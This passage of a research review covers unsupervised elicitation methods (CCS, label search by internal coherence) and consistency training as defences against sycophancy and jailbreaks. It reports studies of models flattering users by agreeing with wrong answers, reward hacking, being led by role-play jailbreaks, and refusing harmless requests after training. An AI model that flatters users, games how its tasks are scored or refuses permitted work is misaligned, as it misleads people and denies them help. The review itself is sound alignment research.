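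The number of candidates may matter less than either side suggests. Choosing one of a million viewpoints takes about 20 bits, so in principle 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions with known answers would be enough. The difficulty is finding questions that exclude the labellers' own viewpoint, because someone has to supply the correct answers to questions that the labellers get wrong.

Later work tried to fix CCS by grouping similar pairs of texts and normalising each group separately, so that an added word or opinion stands out less. But *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge either.

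### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, asked for much more than agreement within pairs. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a complete set of labels with a high score, where

score = α × (sum over examples of log P(label | example, all the other labels)) − number of contradictions.

A pretrained language model supplies the probabilities, and α sets their weight. The sum is high if the labels follow a pattern that the model can infer from the other examples. Simple rules define what counts as a contradiction. For instance, two different answers to one maths problem can't both be right, and if reply A is better than reply B, B can't be better than A.

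The search starts with about eight random labels. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that is most probable under the model given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and, to avoid getting stuck, occasionally keeps one that lowers it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the finished labels. The table compares the result with fine-tuning on existing labels and with CCS.

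| Task | Label search | Existing labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | not reported |

The existing labels were correct answers, except in the third row, where they came from individual crowd workers. In that row, the label search did better than human supervision. On the blog posts, five human annotators averaged 60%, so a model that imitated them could not have reached 80%.

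The second row comes closest to the human simulator problem because its questions are about things many people get wrong. A model that labelled claims by popular opinion would do badly on them. The labels found by the search were mostly correct, although Wen and colleagues couldn't check whether the model had seen this public benchmark in training.

They also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Its reward model learned from 5,000 comparisons without human labels. The assistant scored about the same overall as one trained with production-quality human labels, but higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

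The logical rules contributed little to finding the truth. Without them, accuracy on common misconceptions fell only moderately, but on the comparisons of replies the search almost always gave every example the same label, which is very predictable but useless. The rules exclude trivial solutions like this one, and the pretrained model determines which of the remaining solutions is selected.

That choice depends on what the model already represents. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then used the method to judge which of two poems was better. Its judgments matched that person's preferences no better than chance, because the model's representation of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun.

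### A simplicity prior made of text

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) connects this method to description length. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under the pretrained model. The negative of this logarithm is the number of bits needed to encode the answers using the model. Wen's score is similar, except that the model predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. Searching for coherent labels therefore amounts to applying a simplicity prior in which "simple" means easy for the pretrained model to predict.

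The most coherent set of answers can differ from the set formed by taking the most popular answer to each question. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Mustard is more common on burgers, at 35%, and ketchup is more common on fries, but only 17.5% of people choose both. Mayonnaise on both is the more coherent pair because it takes 1.74 bits to encode, compared with 2.51 for mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries.

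This helps if the truth is the simplest pattern, and a small difference in how predictable the labels are can decide whether it is. Suppose the model gives each label 90% probability when the labels are true, and 92% when they match what most people believe. Over 2,560 examples, the size of Wen's training set for common misconceptions, the total log-probability would be about 81 bits higher for the popular beliefs.

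Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a method that combines coherence with N correct labels on randomly chosen questions. If the true answers take B bits under the pretrained model, then with probability 1 − δ the method's accuracy is at least

1 − √((4B + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N).

With 10,000 labels and δ = 0.05, this is about 80% if the truth takes 100 bits, but only 37% if it takes 1,000. The guarantee gives no information without labels, and it doesn't cover labels that come only from easy questions.

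Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how well unsupervised elicitation methods work when something other than truth is easier to find. They gave a model pairs of maths solutions, one correct and one wrong, and wrote in the prompt that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers instead added extra punctuation to a random solution, accuracy usually fell by less than 5 points.

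They also used political statements, which the model could sort by accuracy or by political leaning. Even when the prompt asked for accuracy, almost every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The methods were also overconfident about questions with no factual answer, and were about as confident in political value judgements as in maths.

Canavan and colleagues tested CCS but not Wen's search itself. They replaced the search with a method that needs less compute, which repeatedly labels examples using its own previous labels. Earlier work had found this method about as accurate. Combining many probes, or adding some labelled easy questions, helped only in some cases.

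These results don't show that consistency can select the direct translator. When the methods found the truth, they did so because it was already prominent in the pretrained model. Developers would also have trouble noticing a failure, since they would use such methods mainly where they have no correct labels to compare with.

### The same answer with and without pressure

Consistency training has a more modest aim. It starts with a model that answers well when asked plainly, and trains it to answer the same way when the prompt contains something irrelevant, such as a user's guess. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) records the model's answer y to the plain prompt and minimises

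−log P(y | prompt with the irrelevant text added).

Activation consistency training (ACT) penalises the squared distance between the model's activations on the two prompts, over the text they share at the end. It uses the plain prompt's activations as the target instead of an answer, and a stop-gradient keeps them fixed.

Both versions made models less likely to agree with a user who suggested a wrong answer, without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions. On Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, ACT raised the share of wrong suggestions the model resisted from 49% to 64%. Copying in the activations from the plain prompt raised it to 86%, so training achieved less than half of the possible gain.

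The researchers also tried prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role-play. On one set of these prompts, BCT reduced the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. ACT caused fewer such refusals but blocked far fewer attacks.

In these cases, the consistency requirement clearly removes contradictions between a model's answers. But it can't improve the answer to the plain prompt, because that answer is the target. Irpan and colleagues warn that the method could make a model consistently unsafe. For the disguised requests, they kept only examples where the model had refused the plain version.

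In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open-weight models to misbehave in specific ways, producing 108 altered models. They then applied seven consistency methods, including BCT, ACT, and training a model on whichever of its own answers it was most confident in. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 80% of runs. But agreement with users' wrong answers fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method, and more often rose.

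Part of their explanation is a theorem that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers makes bad answers more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad, and less common if they are less likely to be bad. Suppose 60% of a model's answers flatter the user. If flattering answers always score higher than the others, the highest-scoring of three is flattering 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). If they always score lower, it is flattering 22% of the time (0.6³).

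In the experiments, however, training on the model's own answers without selection accounted for much of the improvement in reward hacking. Selection and self-revision contributed to the rise in flattery. The effect of a consistency method therefore depends on which behaviour is already stable in the model, and a human simulator's mistakes may be very stable.

### New questions, new cues and new positions

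*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends consistency training to other parts of a model by matching attention patterns, which determine how much each part of a text influences the others. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) trains a model to choose an answer about equally often with and without a hint. In October 2026, Gupta, Zhang and Jin compared these two methods with BCT and ACT on two small models in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. All the training prompts put a hint such as "I believe the answer is B" before the question.

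On new questions, each method removed 80% to 100% of the cases where a wrong hint changed a correct answer, provided the hint came first, as in training. When the hint came after the answer options, ACT and the attention method removed only 14% to 28%. The other two methods gave more varied results. All four were also less effective against other kinds of misleading text, such as example questions with wrong answers.

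Overall, BCT reduced the influence of correct hints at least as much as that of wrong ones. This follows from the training objective, which a model can satisfy perfectly by ignoring every hint. If a model overlooks the fourth chair and answers "three" when asked plainly, BCT trains it to keep answering "three" after a user correctly says there are four. Gupta and colleagues tried changing the BCT targets according to whether the hint was right, even using the correct labels, but this mostly weakened the effect on both kinds of hint.

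Placing training hints at four different positions made BCT effective for hints at the end of the prompt too, but on one of the two models it halved the effect for hints at the front. Covering more kinds of input may therefore weaken the effect on some of them, at least in models this small.

Training also left in place the main route from a hint to the answer. Before training, a few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, carried much of the hint's influence. After training, resetting these heads to the values they would have had without the hint corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. A hint in a form that training didn't cover can still change the answer through the same heads.
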